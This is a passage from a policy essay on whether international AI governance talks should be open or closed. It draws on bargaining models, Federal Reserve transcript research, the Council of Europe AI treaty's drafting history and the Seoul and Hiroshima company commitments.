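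The critics also object that the United States government took little or no part in the Dialogue. Better access for civil society can't make up for this, because a rights group that persuades every government in the room still hasn't reached the one with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

Some governments also want more openness. Albert Rösti delivered the Freedom Online Coalition's call for it in Geneva. That call may matter more in 2027 than similar ones from civil society, because the coalition's members will have a say in the consultations. They could ask the co-chairs to publish drafts or admit observers, and they would find it hard to oppose such a request from anyone else.

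### The proposed Citizens' Track

Most proposals for opening the Dialogue concern organisations, but Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about 30 supporters, wants to involve ordinary people through "community assemblies and global citizen deliberation". Members of an assembly hear evidence, discuss it over several sessions and agree on recommendations. Organisers often choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the wider population.

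Connected by Data, one of the three groups behind the 2023 open letter to Sunak, is running the campaign's secretariat for now. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Global Citizens' Assembly and several universities. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva session, and on 31 July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops online and in the United States to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

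An assembly would give its members time to learn about the subject, whereas most people in the Paris consultation only voted on short proposals. And if the organisers chose members by lottery, the result would not depend on who happened to see an online invitation.

Someone has to pay for recruitment, translation, expert witnesses and members' time. The organisers also need comparable questions and methods, or the results from different countries will be hard to combine. If a community chooses its own members and experts, the discussion may be lively but provide little evidence of what the wider public thinks. In some countries, people could not safely criticise their government's use of AI.

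The results then have to reach the people drafting the text. The co-chairs could arrange much of this without a new resolution. Paragraph 7 lets them choose the topics, so they could ask assemblies about those topics early, and paragraph 8 already requires the consultations to take stakeholders' contributions into account. But there is no duty to reply to those contributions. Without one, the assemblies' individual proposals could go without a public answer, as in the Paris consultation.

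Some governments may object that they already represent their citizens at the UN. A citizens' track would be easier to defend if it only advised governments. Its supporters would also have to accept results they dislike, since an assembly might choose faster access to AI over the restrictions that many rights groups want.

### New York, May 2027

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs of the second Dialogue: Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea respectively. They will lead the May session and the consultations between governments. The session will take place alongside a UN forum on science and technology, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

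The UN plans another round of written submissions and regional consultations. As of early December, registration has not opened, and the UN does not appear to have published a timetable for the consultations or rules on who may observe them. The UN sets the format of each Dialogue separately, and Global Partners Digital warns groups not to assume that taking part in one session guarantees a place at the next.

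The five coalitions want the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting on internet policy that falls between the two Dialogues, to hear outside views and work on the agenda. Participants at the meeting reported by the Global Network Initiative also asked for more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and use the submissions.

Timing will affect how much such input can achieve. If governments hold most of their consultations before May, stakeholders will need the topics and a first draft early in the year to contribute usefully in New York. If governments start afterwards, the session could inform the talks, but no further meeting of the Dialogue is scheduled before the review begins where stakeholders could respond to a draft.

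## Why governments and companies negotiate in private

Governments may well want to agree the text for the UN review in private, as leaders and companies did on Bletchley's second day. Summit hosts rarely publish a full defence of closed talks, so outsiders must infer most of their reasons. Officials in other fields have defended private meetings at length, and researchers have tested some of their claims.

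### Reasons for closing the door

People tend to speak more freely when they don't expect their words to be published. A minister may need to admit that officials can't yet test the models they are supposed to regulate, or a company that one of its safeguards failed. When Congress wanted full records of the meetings of the committee that sets American interest rates in 1993, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned that "the tentative posing of new ideas would likely disappear" (quoted in Gardner and Woolley, 2017, *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*).

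Negotiators also need room to change position. A delegate who drops a demand they made in public has to explain why. In private, the delegate can offer to drop it, ask what the other side would give in return, and withdraw the offer if the answer is disappointing. Many agreements also trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and a concession seen without the gain looks like surrender. Meade and Stasavage, in a summary of their research on the Federal Reserve, recall that James Madison thought secrecy had been critical to the success of the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787.

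The other reasons are more specific to AI. Except where an official is named, they are inferences about what hosts and companies probably have in mind.

- **National security.** A briefing on how a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen would be useful to attackers. It might also reveal how a government obtained the information. Nobody can take such details back once they are out.
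- **Trade secrets.** Companies are more willing to let governments test unreleased models if they trust officials to keep training methods and launch plans from competitors. Without that trust, governments might know less about the most capable systems.
- **Speed.** A consultation takes weeks, and a dangerous new capability may not leave that much time.
- **Small numbers.** Large meetings leave little time for conversation, and the UK said it wanted to keep Bletchley small.
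- **Rival states.** Before Bletchley, Sunak defended inviting China by arguing that a serious strategy had to involve the leading AI powers. American and Chinese officials may find it easier to explore a deal if neither side has to look tough for an audience at home.

Governments also have less flattering motives for closing meetings, such as avoiding embarrassing public questions about promises they haven't kept. Privacy also helps a host courting investment, since a minister who wants a company to build a data centre has little reason to let a trade union question its chief executive in front of the press. Ireland prepared its Dublin summit with its agency for attracting foreign companies, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

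Austin (2026) describes a recent American example in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press. In late September, President Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to Washington, where they signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The accord appears to give federal approval for the companies to meet regularly about safety standards, which might otherwise raise problems under competition law. Austin objects that a few executives and officials are making such decisions in private, and cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down. If officials know that most voters disagree with them, privacy protects them from criticism as well as helping them deliberate.

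A meeting can be private for both good and bad reasons, and outsiders can seldom tell which were decisive. It is more useful to ask what privacy allows the participants to do.

### Bargaining with and without an audience

In *Open-door or closed-door?*, the political scientist David Stasavage uses a mathematical model to compare public and private negotiations. In the model, citizens send a delegate to bargain for them but can't be sure that the delegate shares their interests. If they can watch, the delegate has a reason to prove loyalty by making tougher demands than the citizens' interests require. The other side's delegate does the same, and the talks may collapse even though a deal would have suited both publics.

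When delegates negotiate in private, citizens see only the result, so delegates gain nothing from posturing and can compromise more easily. But a delegate who secretly favours another interest, such as a company that might offer them a job, can also serve it with less risk.

Delegates may also posture to look competent. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* presents a model in which citizens are unsure how skilled their negotiator is. In the model, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively when talks are public, to hide their weakness.

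Both problems depend on the chance of being seen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a delegate gains 3 from reaching a compromise but loses 4 if people at home see them conceding. If the chance of being seen is *p*, the expected gain is 3 − 4*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.75. Suppose the same delegate could also gain 2 by favouring a company, but would lose 5 if seen doing so. The expected gain from this is 2 − 5*p*, so the delegate is deterred only when *p* is above 0.4.

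| Chance of being seen | Expected gain from compromising | Expected gain from favouring the company | What the delegate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Both |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | Compromises only |
| 0.9 | −0.6 | −2.5 | Neither |

Between 0.4 and 0.75, the public gets the compromise without the favour. A partly open meeting can therefore work better than a completely open or completely closed one.

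This middle range doesn't always exist. Suppose voters are so hostile to the other country that the delegate loses 10 instead of 4 when seen to concede. The delegate will then compromise only if the chance of being seen is below 0.3, which is too low to deter the favour.

The solution is to make concessions less visible than favours to companies. The organisers could keep early offers confidential, so that the chance of seeing a concession is 0.1, and publish every meeting with companies, so that the chance of seeing a favour is 0.9. Compromising then brings an expected gain of 2, even with the hostile voters, while favouring the company brings an expected loss of 2.5.

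In practice nobody can set these chances exactly, because delegates leak information and a final text often reveals who gave way. The two kinds of behaviour also overlap, because a government may present a company's wishes as its own offer.

The example also wrongly treats every compromise as good. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, argues that private talks help governments to settle but also let them strike deals at the expense of other countries. Two governments at an AI summit could likewise agree to drop a clause on surveillance without giving the people under surveillance any say.

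### Publicity and the quality of argument

Supporters of openness sometimes claim that it also improves what people say. A speaker in public can't easily argue "this suits us" and has to offer reasons that others might accept. The political theorist Simone Chambers agreed that publicity could have this effect, but argued in 2004 that a large audience also tempts speakers into slogans and flattery. In her view, people may be more thoughtful in private, but they can overlook the interests of anyone who is absent.

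The political scientist Daniel Naurin studied business lobbyists in the European Union and found little support for the idea that publicity makes arguments more public-spirited. Lobbyists already appealed to the common good in private. This makes sense, since an official who grants a company's request will later need a respectable reason for it.

Naurin also distinguished between making information available and people receiving it. Whether people receive it affects the chance of being seen in the example above. If a ministry posts a list of its meetings with companies and no journalist or campaigner reads it, the list will deter very little.

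### What happened at the Federal Reserve

Researchers can rarely compare private and public versions of the same meeting, because private meetings tend to leave no full record. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee is an exception. Staff began taping its meetings in the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased.

In fact, staff had kept typed transcripts. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how most members found this out in October 1993. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. The transcripts show how members spoke when they thought nobody would ever read their words, and how they spoke afterwards.

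Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to test whether publication discouraged disagreement. In that period, Greenspan would propose an interest rate and the other members would respond. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud, even when the researchers accounted for the state of the economy.

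*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts for voting members, excluding 1993. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Spoken disagreements with Greenspan | 48 (15%) | 27 (8%) |
| Formal votes against the proposal | 35 (11%) | 13 (4%) |
| Spoke against the proposal but voted for it | 27 | 16 |

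Spoken disagreement fell by almost half, but formal dissent fell even more. Publishing the transcripts doesn't easily explain the larger fall, because the Federal Reserve had published members' votes all along. Something else probably changed too, such as the membership or the economy. Meade and Stasavage report that publication had no effect on votes once they controlled for other influences, which supports their interpretation, but the raw counts don't isolate the effect of publication.

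Disagreement was also uncommon throughout. Meade (2005) found that between 1989 and 1997, voting members voiced disagreement in 11.8% of their statements on the interest rate, compared with 19.3% for members who had no vote in the year they spoke.

Gardner and Woolley doubt that the transcripts did much harm. They point out that disagreement fell only slightly and that new members during the period were more moderate. They examined every transcript from 1978 to 2007 and counted sentences containing words that people use when reasoning. The share of these sentences rose from 14.3% before the change to 18.6% after it, but most of the increase began when Greenspan became chair in 1987. After controlling for leadership and other factors, they found no significant effect of publication on reasoning. Members did become more formal, but this effect mostly faded.

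Counting such words measures thought only roughly, since a member can use "because" in a prepared speech that responds to nobody. Hansen and colleagues looked at more aspects of the discussion, using software that sorts text by topic. They analyzed the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare, separately from the more spontaneous discussion of interest rates.

In the interest-rate discussion, members spoke about 30% more words after the change and used 45% more numbers, but they made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. The discussion drew on more data but became less like a conversation. Some of the drop in short remarks may be because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993.

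The researchers compared newer members with more experienced ones to separate the effect of publication from other changes at the time. Newcomers have a greater need to build a reputation, so publication should affect them more. In the interest-rate discussion, they did become more cautious than their colleagues, asking fewer questions, keeping to fewer topics and using less language associated with dissent. But in the discussion of the economy they brought more data and raised a wider range of topics, apparently because they had prepared harder. Colleagues, Greenspan in particular, also took up the newcomers' topics more often than before. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity.

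*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses records from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members would recommend the right policy with and without publication. Publication reduced dissent on average but made correct recommendations more likely overall, so less disagreement doesn't have to mean worse decisions. Publication helped in recessions and did some harm in booms. These results depend on the researchers' model of the economy and of what members wanted, so they are less direct evidence than a count of questions.

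### Where the real discussion goes

Greenspan had predicted that publication would push members into private conversations before the official meeting. Swank and colleagues find some evidence that he was right. Laurence Meyer, a member from 1996 to 2002, wrote that the Washington-based governors discussed the outlook the day before the full committee met. He described these talks as a much truer exchange of ideas than the next day's prepared statements. The presidents of the regional reserve banks did not take part.

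If debate moves into informal talks, openness can leave less connected members worse off, because others settle their views before the official meeting. Hansen and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the results were stronger among the regional presidents, who were the members least able to join informal talks in Washington.

Diplomats have the same option. *Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that negotiators have reasons to move sensitive subjects to less visible places when international meetings open to the public. It examines negotiations from 1990 to 2019 in the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws, and pays particular attention to informal breaks. Swank and colleagues also cite Stasavage's earlier finding that ministers in the Council presented a united front and used lower-level committees to keep disagreements out of public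 view.

An AI summit offers plenty of opportunities to negotiate in private, including dinners, meetings in hotel suites and weeks of calls between officials beforehand. Filming the plenary would do little to expose a deal that governments had already reached by phone.

### How far the Federal Reserve resembles a summit

The Federal Reserve studies are good evidence that people change how they speak when they expect their words to be published, but much weaker evidence that diplomats would fail to agree if their talks were published.

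The Federal Reserve data do not show the kind of collapse that Stasavage's bargaining model predicts, because the committee's members are experts with a shared task and can decide by vote. Governments at a summit, by contrast, often want different things, and any of them can refuse to sign.

Publicity may even push the two groups in opposite directions, so the same rule could make a committee too polite and a negotiation too hostile. Central bankers who want to seem competent have a reason to agree with a respected chair, while delegates have a reason to disagree with the other side if they want to seem loyal.

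The timing also differs, because Federal Reserve members knew that the public wouldn't see their words for five years, whereas a live stream would expose a minister the same day. Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, wrote in a 2014 review for the Bank of England, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee*, that live broadcasting might make members prepare more thoroughly but would probably damage genuine discussion. The transcript studies can't test this because the meetings were not broadcast. They do suggest that publishing transcripts after a long delay does less harm than Greenspan feared.

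### Which parts of a summit need privacy

A host may have a good reason to close one session and then use it to justify closing the whole event. Warsh avoided this by treating the Bank of England's two meeting days differently. LSE's *Warsh review why too much transparency is a bad thing* explains that the first day was for open-ended discussion and the second was for members to state their preferred policy and decide. Summit hosts can likewise decide for each session whether to close it.

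| Part of a summit | Reasons for privacy that have real force | Reasons that have little force |
|---|---|---|
| Security briefings | National security, trade secrets | Room to change position |
| Drafting | Candour, room to change position, rival states | Trade secrets, and usually national security |
| Speeches | None in normal cases | All of them |
| Guest lists | The personal safety of a few guests | All the others |

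**Security briefings** have the strongest claim to secrecy, but that claim applies more to their content than to their existence. A host can usually announce that leaders received a briefing on cyberattacks without describing the attacks. The claim also weakens as the audience grows. If officials from a rival state are in the room, a government has already decided that the rival may hear the information, so it needs a different reason to keep out a vetted expert from a charity. That reason may be to keep the information from criminals and terrorists, but this would justify a ban on publication better than a ban on the expert.

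The argument that private talks protect trade secrets has a similar problem. Ten companies were parties to the testing plan at Bletchley, and a company is unlikely to reveal its most valuable methods in front of its competitors. Protecting trade secrets is a much better reason to close a meeting between one company and a government testing institute than to close a summit session.

Candour and flexibility matter most during drafting, particularly when delegates first exchange offers. They matter less as the text settles, because delegates have less left to trade. The need for them also doesn't explain why companies should be present while unions are absent. A government that speaks candidly in front of a chief executive is trusting that person to keep a confidence, and it could ask the same of a union leader. Some campaigners might refuse this condition or break it, and a host could fairly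 exclude them.

Speed is a good reason to skip consultation in an emergency, but a poor one when officials have spent months preparing a declaration. The wish to keep a meeting small justifies limiting seats, but it doesn't settle who should get them. Nor does it justify withholding documents afterwards, because publishing them doesn't make the meeting any larger.

Speeches need almost no confidentiality, since ministers and executives write them for an audience. A speaker who says one thing in the hall and another at home may prefer a closed session, but the session should be open so that people can notice the inconsistency.

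A published guest list shows who had access, but not what anyone said. It makes favours to companies easier to notice but leaves concessions between governments hidden. A host may need to withhold the name of a dissident or someone under threat. Otherwise, the most likely reason to delay a list is to avoid complaints while it could still be changed, though this is an inference and the cause could also be disorganisation.

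### The UK's Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, he warned a parliamentary committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

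The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

A neutral mediator has to learn what each side could accept, and governments won't reveal that if the answer may become public. American officials have particular reason for caution, since Austin reports that Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI development. In a private call, an American official might explore a duty to disclose incidents, but would find it hard to do so on camera. Chinese officials may also have limits that they would rather not discuss in front of American allies.

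Those reasons apply to talks between governments, but not to the subjects of the Compact, which Britain has already announced, or to the names of the companies and groups that British officials consult. Speed isn't a strong reason for secrecy either, despite Burnham's sense of urgency, because the presidency lasts a year and the government could consult outsiders while it negotiates.

The clause on incidents deserves the most attention because someone will have to define an incident, and AI companies would benefit from a narrow definition. A small change in wording could release them from reporting many failures, and few members of the public would notice. This is the favour to a company in the bargaining example. Britain could deter it by publishing its contacts with companies on that clause while keeping other governments' offers confidential. It would also be odd to keep those contacts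 secret when the clause is itself a promise of disclosure.

### An international monitoring body

Proposed international bodies for monitoring advanced AI would hold sensitive information for as long as they existed, whereas a summit needs secrecy for a few days. Their inspectors might see unreleased models, security weaknesses and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Companies and governments would have good reasons to refuse access if they expected these bodies to publish all of this.

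In a comparable case at the Bank of England, Warsh advised against publishing transcripts from its financial stability committee for the time being, partly because the discussions were full of confidential information about individual banks. The International Atomic Energy Agency also keeps most details of its nuclear site inspections confidential but publishes overall conclusions every year.

During the founding negotiations, governments would need some privacy to trade offers on inspection powers, but the body's mandate, budget and voting rules contain no trade secrets. The body also wouldn't have to hide how many inspections it had carried out, or whether a company had refused one, unless the refusal itself revealed a security weakness. Publishing refusals could encourage companies to cooperate because a refusal might embarrass them.

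According to Austin, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already building the industry's own version, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund and which would coordinate incident reporting and pre-release tests. The companies say they modelled it on the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Austin objects that a government agency supervises the stockbrokers' body, while none would supervise the AI version.

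That objection matters more when the findings are confidential. If the public can't see an inspection report, someone independent of the companies has to be able to read it. An international body run by governments could do this, but only if it were also independent of the companies. Its inspectors would need technical skills that the companies also look for, so some might hope for a job with a company they were inspecting. The reasons for publishing the interests of the UN Scientific Panel's members also apply to these inspectors, and the jobs they take afterwards should be published too.

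## What exclusion does to agreements and to accountability

Critics say closed talks narrow the agenda, weaken agreements, produce promises that nobody tracks and reduce legitimacy. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a final text that disappoints campaigners doesn't prove that closed talks weakened it, since governments might have weakened it in open talks too.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is the best case for testing that claim. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. The treaty's negotiators moved the drafting into a group for governments only, but several drafts are public, so outsiders can see what changed and roughly when.

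### How observers lost sight of the drafting

The work began in 2019 with a preparatory committee, which studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Civil society groups were observers, who could take part but not vote. They attended all the meetings for two years, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). The article was written by members of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US group that was an observer and later lost access to the drafting.

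In 2022 a new committee took over to negotiate the treaty. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), kept 21 named organisations as observers, including Human Rights Watch, Global Partners Digital and the International Chamber of Commerce. The terms also required the committee to strengthen the "meaningful participation of civil society" in its work where relevant.

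The official minutes, the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), date the decision to exclude observers to September 2022, although people often date it to January 2023. The committee then set up a Drafting Group limited to "potential Parties", the states and the EU that might join the treaty. Six observers, including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials, asked in a letter to join the group or at least to watch it. Four member states supported closer observation at the January meeting, but the committee kept its decision.

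The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, proposed a procedure that left observers with some access:

1. At a full meeting of the committee, everyone could comment and propose wording.
2. The Drafting Group then met without the observers.
3. Within a few days, everyone would receive the new draft and an explanation of the changes.
4. Everyone could comment again, up to and during the next full meeting.

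Observers could therefore learn what had changed and the official reason for it, but not which government had asked for a change, who had resisted it or what anyone had offered in return. They still had far more information than groups outside an AI summit, which rarely see a draft.

The procedure depended on observers having time to read the drafts. In January, Schneider apologised that a revised draft had been ready only the week before. Before the last round, in March 2024, Emilio De Capitani, a trustee of CAIDP's European branch, warned that observers would have less than 24 hours to study the final changes (De Capitani, in *The CoE Convention on AI*).

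The rule itself didn't favour companies over campaigners, because business observers also lost access to the drafting process. The International Chamber of Commerce had been considering a working group to follow and contribute to the drafting, according to its *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022).

Companies could still lobby the governments inside the group. In January 2024 the American software trade association SIIA (2024) urged US Secretary of State Antony Blinken to keep binding standards for private industry out of the treaty. A rights group could write to Blinken too, but it would have been asking the US government to change a position that the companies wanted it to keep.

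### Who wanted a closed group

The United States asked for civil society to be excluded from negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to the Brussels news site Euractiv. Its report is quoted in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe. The report says the United States wanted to avoid "countries' positions becoming public", a version of the argument that negotiators need room to change position.

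Euractiv's anonymous sources also disputed the official account of September 2022, saying that the committee had taken no formal decision and that its secretariat, under pressure from Washington, had recorded the American proposal as agreed. The minutes contradict this. In any case, the committee upheld the closed group in January. The United States had no vote, so the member states could have overruled it.

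They had a reason not to, because the Council of Europe wanted the United States to sign. Schneider gave a more general defence, saying that involving outside groups was normal practice but did not mean opening "every single step and discussion".

The Council of Europe has precedents for both open and closed drafting. The CAIDP paper notes that civil society had a seat when the Council modernised its privacy convention, whereas its 2001 cybercrime treaty set the precedent for closed drafting. It also blames the EU. The European Commission had told EU governments to slow the talks until the EU had finished its own AI Act, and many delegates came from economic ministries and had little background in human rights. The choice of delegates may have shaped the treaty as much as the absence of civil society observers did.

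The excluded groups kept pressing the negotiators. In January 2023, AlgorithmWatch and six partners reminded them of their mandate in a joint statement, *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*. A second joint statement, published that July in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), called for a broad treaty without blanket exemptions for defence or national security. According to De Capitani, the signatories also complained that governments had shut them out of both formal and informal drafting meetings.

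Before the final round, more than 90 organisations and prominent academics joined an open letter, according to CAIDP. The letter, as published by ARTICLE 19, asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. These were the main points still open in the latest public draft, so the signatories knew which issues to address even though they were not present at the talks.

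### What changed between the drafts

Schneider wrote the first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which was restricted until Statewatch published it. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in January 2023, and the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in July. In December the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with competing options side by side. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

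| Version | Private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered, with extra duties for public bodies | Defence exempt; some individual rights open to limits on security grounds |
| January 2023 | Covered | Defence exempt |
| July 2023 | Covered by implication, since the scope names neither sector | No general exemption, but states may limit the principles on security and defence grounds that the law already allows |
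| December 2023 | Three options, from equal coverage to gradual steps | Four options on security; a proposal to exempt defence |
| September 2024 | Each state chooses how to address the risks | Security activities need not be covered; defence exempt |

(Statewatch describes the first draft as covering only the public sector, but its Article 4 applies to public and private actors alike.)

Article 3 of the final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires a state to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the state must address risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It can either apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. In its commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) explains that a state doesn't necessarily need new legislation and may use voluntary measures.

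This compromise does not give companies the exemption the United States had wanted, but it lets a government meet its obligation without binding them. It most resembles the second option in the December draft, under which states would have taken "appropriate steps" on private companies.

The final wording on national security is looser than the first option in December. That option covered the protection of "essential" security interests and applied only "if" a state respected international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The commentary narrows the exemption slightly. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers systems with both security and civilian uses when a state uses them for civilian purposes.

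Negotiators also dropped other provisions. The June 2022 draft would have banned some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. The January 2023 draft gave people a right to human review of AI decisions that affected their human rights, but the July draft did not. The January draft also had an article on protecting health and the environment, which was missing in July and restored in December. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that negotiators removed it again in early 2024.

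### What closure can explain

Closed drafting can't explain the loss of the list of bans, which was already missing from the revised draft of 6 January 2023. Schneider and the secretariat wrote that draft before the Drafting Group had discussed any of the treaty's main obligations, drawing on comments from all delegations, including observers. The right to human review and the article on health and the environment were removed later, while governments were drafting in private, but the timing alone doesn't show that closed drafting caused the removals.

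Governments' own interests explain the treaty's approach to private companies better than civil society's exclusion does. De Capitani writes that the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom wanted from the start to limit the treaty to public authorities. By January 2024 they were threatening not to sign if it covered companies, according to a law firm's summary of the talks, Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). In March the United States was still pressing for an exemption, with Canadian, Japanese and British support, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. Governments that held this position despite press coverage would probably not have dropped it because a few observers were present.

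The EU and the United States both supported the security exemption, so observers who contested it would have faced opposition from both. Digital Watch reports that the European Commission's attempt to align the treaty with the AI Act led to broader exemptions for security, defence and law enforcement than the Act's.

The argument that closure changed the behaviour of European governments is stronger. They had the votes, and many had reason to fear criticism at home for weakening a human rights treaty. In a closed group, a minister could accept "other appropriate measures" without voters learning who had given way. Observers might have told journalists or members of parliament in time to stop it. This is plausible, but the public drafts can't confirm it because they don't name the governments behind each option.

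Information also leaked from the group. In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* reported that governments were discussing a wider security exemption and that some wanted to turn established rights into looser "principles". Outsiders therefore learned a fair amount about the bargaining, but only what insiders chose to pass on.

Publishing the drafts may have helped campaigners prevent a complete exemption for companies. But the EU was already determined to keep companies covered, so nobody can tell how much the campaign added. Exclusion did much clearer damage to accountability than to the text, because campaigners could object to a clause but didn't know which government to hold responsible for it.

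Experts disagree less about the result than about the process. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a report from a Berlin think tank, describes the treaty's flexible principles as a strength but its exemptions as likely to limit its effect (Hoxtell, 2025). Vladislava Stoyanova, a law scholar at Lund University, argues that the treaty must be understood as the product of negotiations at the Council of Europe, which affected how it deals with private companies (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Even CAIDP, which condemned the "secretive procedure", recognised the significance of the outcome.

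### Many signatures, one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). A state that signs the treaty signals support but is not bound by its obligations until it ratifies.

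The treaty takes effect at least three months after it receives five ratifications, three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, according to Irish Tech News. The EU counts towards the five but not the three because it isn't a member state. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, so the compromise on companies won the signature the Council of Europe wanted. Two years later, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and the United Kingdom have all signed, but none has ratified it.

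The treaty lets signatories choose how to cover private companies, and their rules are starting to differ. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The remaining signatories need not declare their choice until they ratify.

Campaigners can still influence these decisions, because ratification usually goes through national parliaments. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly supports them. In April 2024, it urged member states to apply the principles fully to private companies when they ratify, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

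Once the treaty is in force, a conference of the governments that have joined it will review how well they are carrying it out. The Council of Europe says this conference can hold public hearings. Civil society could then question governments, although governments would still write the findings.

### Applying four tests to the Seoul pledges

Accountability means that an actor has to explain its conduct to others, who can question it and impose consequences. For a summit pledge, this requires a specific promise, a public record of what happened, someone able to ask about it, and a consequence for breaking the promise.

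The best-known pledges are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, where civil society made up only a tenth of the entries on the participants list. The UK and South Korean governments secured them from 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

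Each company made an easily checked promise to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. That promise matters more but is much harder to check, because each company decides what counts as sufficient. The broader aims, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) groups under three "outcomes", leave even more to judgement.

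The UK government lists the companies that made the promise, but readers have to search each company's website for a framework to find out which ones kept it. Outside researchers have done some of this work. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected companies' published safety policies and compared their contents, such as the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards and the conditions for halting development. It counted twelve companies with such a policy, all of them among the 20 Seoul signatories.

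That is only a rough measure of compliance. METR was comparing policies, not auditing the Seoul pledge, so it may have left out documents that a company would count as fulfilling its promise. Other companies may have published frameworks since then. A company can also publish a good policy and not follow it, and outsiders can't easily check this without access to its internal tests and decisions.

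Nobody was responsible for questioning the companies, and the Paris statement omitted the report card proposed in the consultations. A host could have put the 20 names on a screen in Paris and asked each company without a framework why it had none.

The commitments also contain no penalty. A company that breaks them risks bad publicity and perhaps tougher regulation. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed them at the time but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. The EU has since given similar duties some legal force through its code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act.

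### What the Hiroshima framework adds

The G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer standard questions, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers on one website. Its first analysis, in September 2025, drew on reports from 20 organisations.

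This is a better public record than the one for Seoul. A researcher can compare two companies' answers to the same question and see when one describes its testing in detail and the other only in general terms. If companies keep reporting, the researcher can also track changes between reports.

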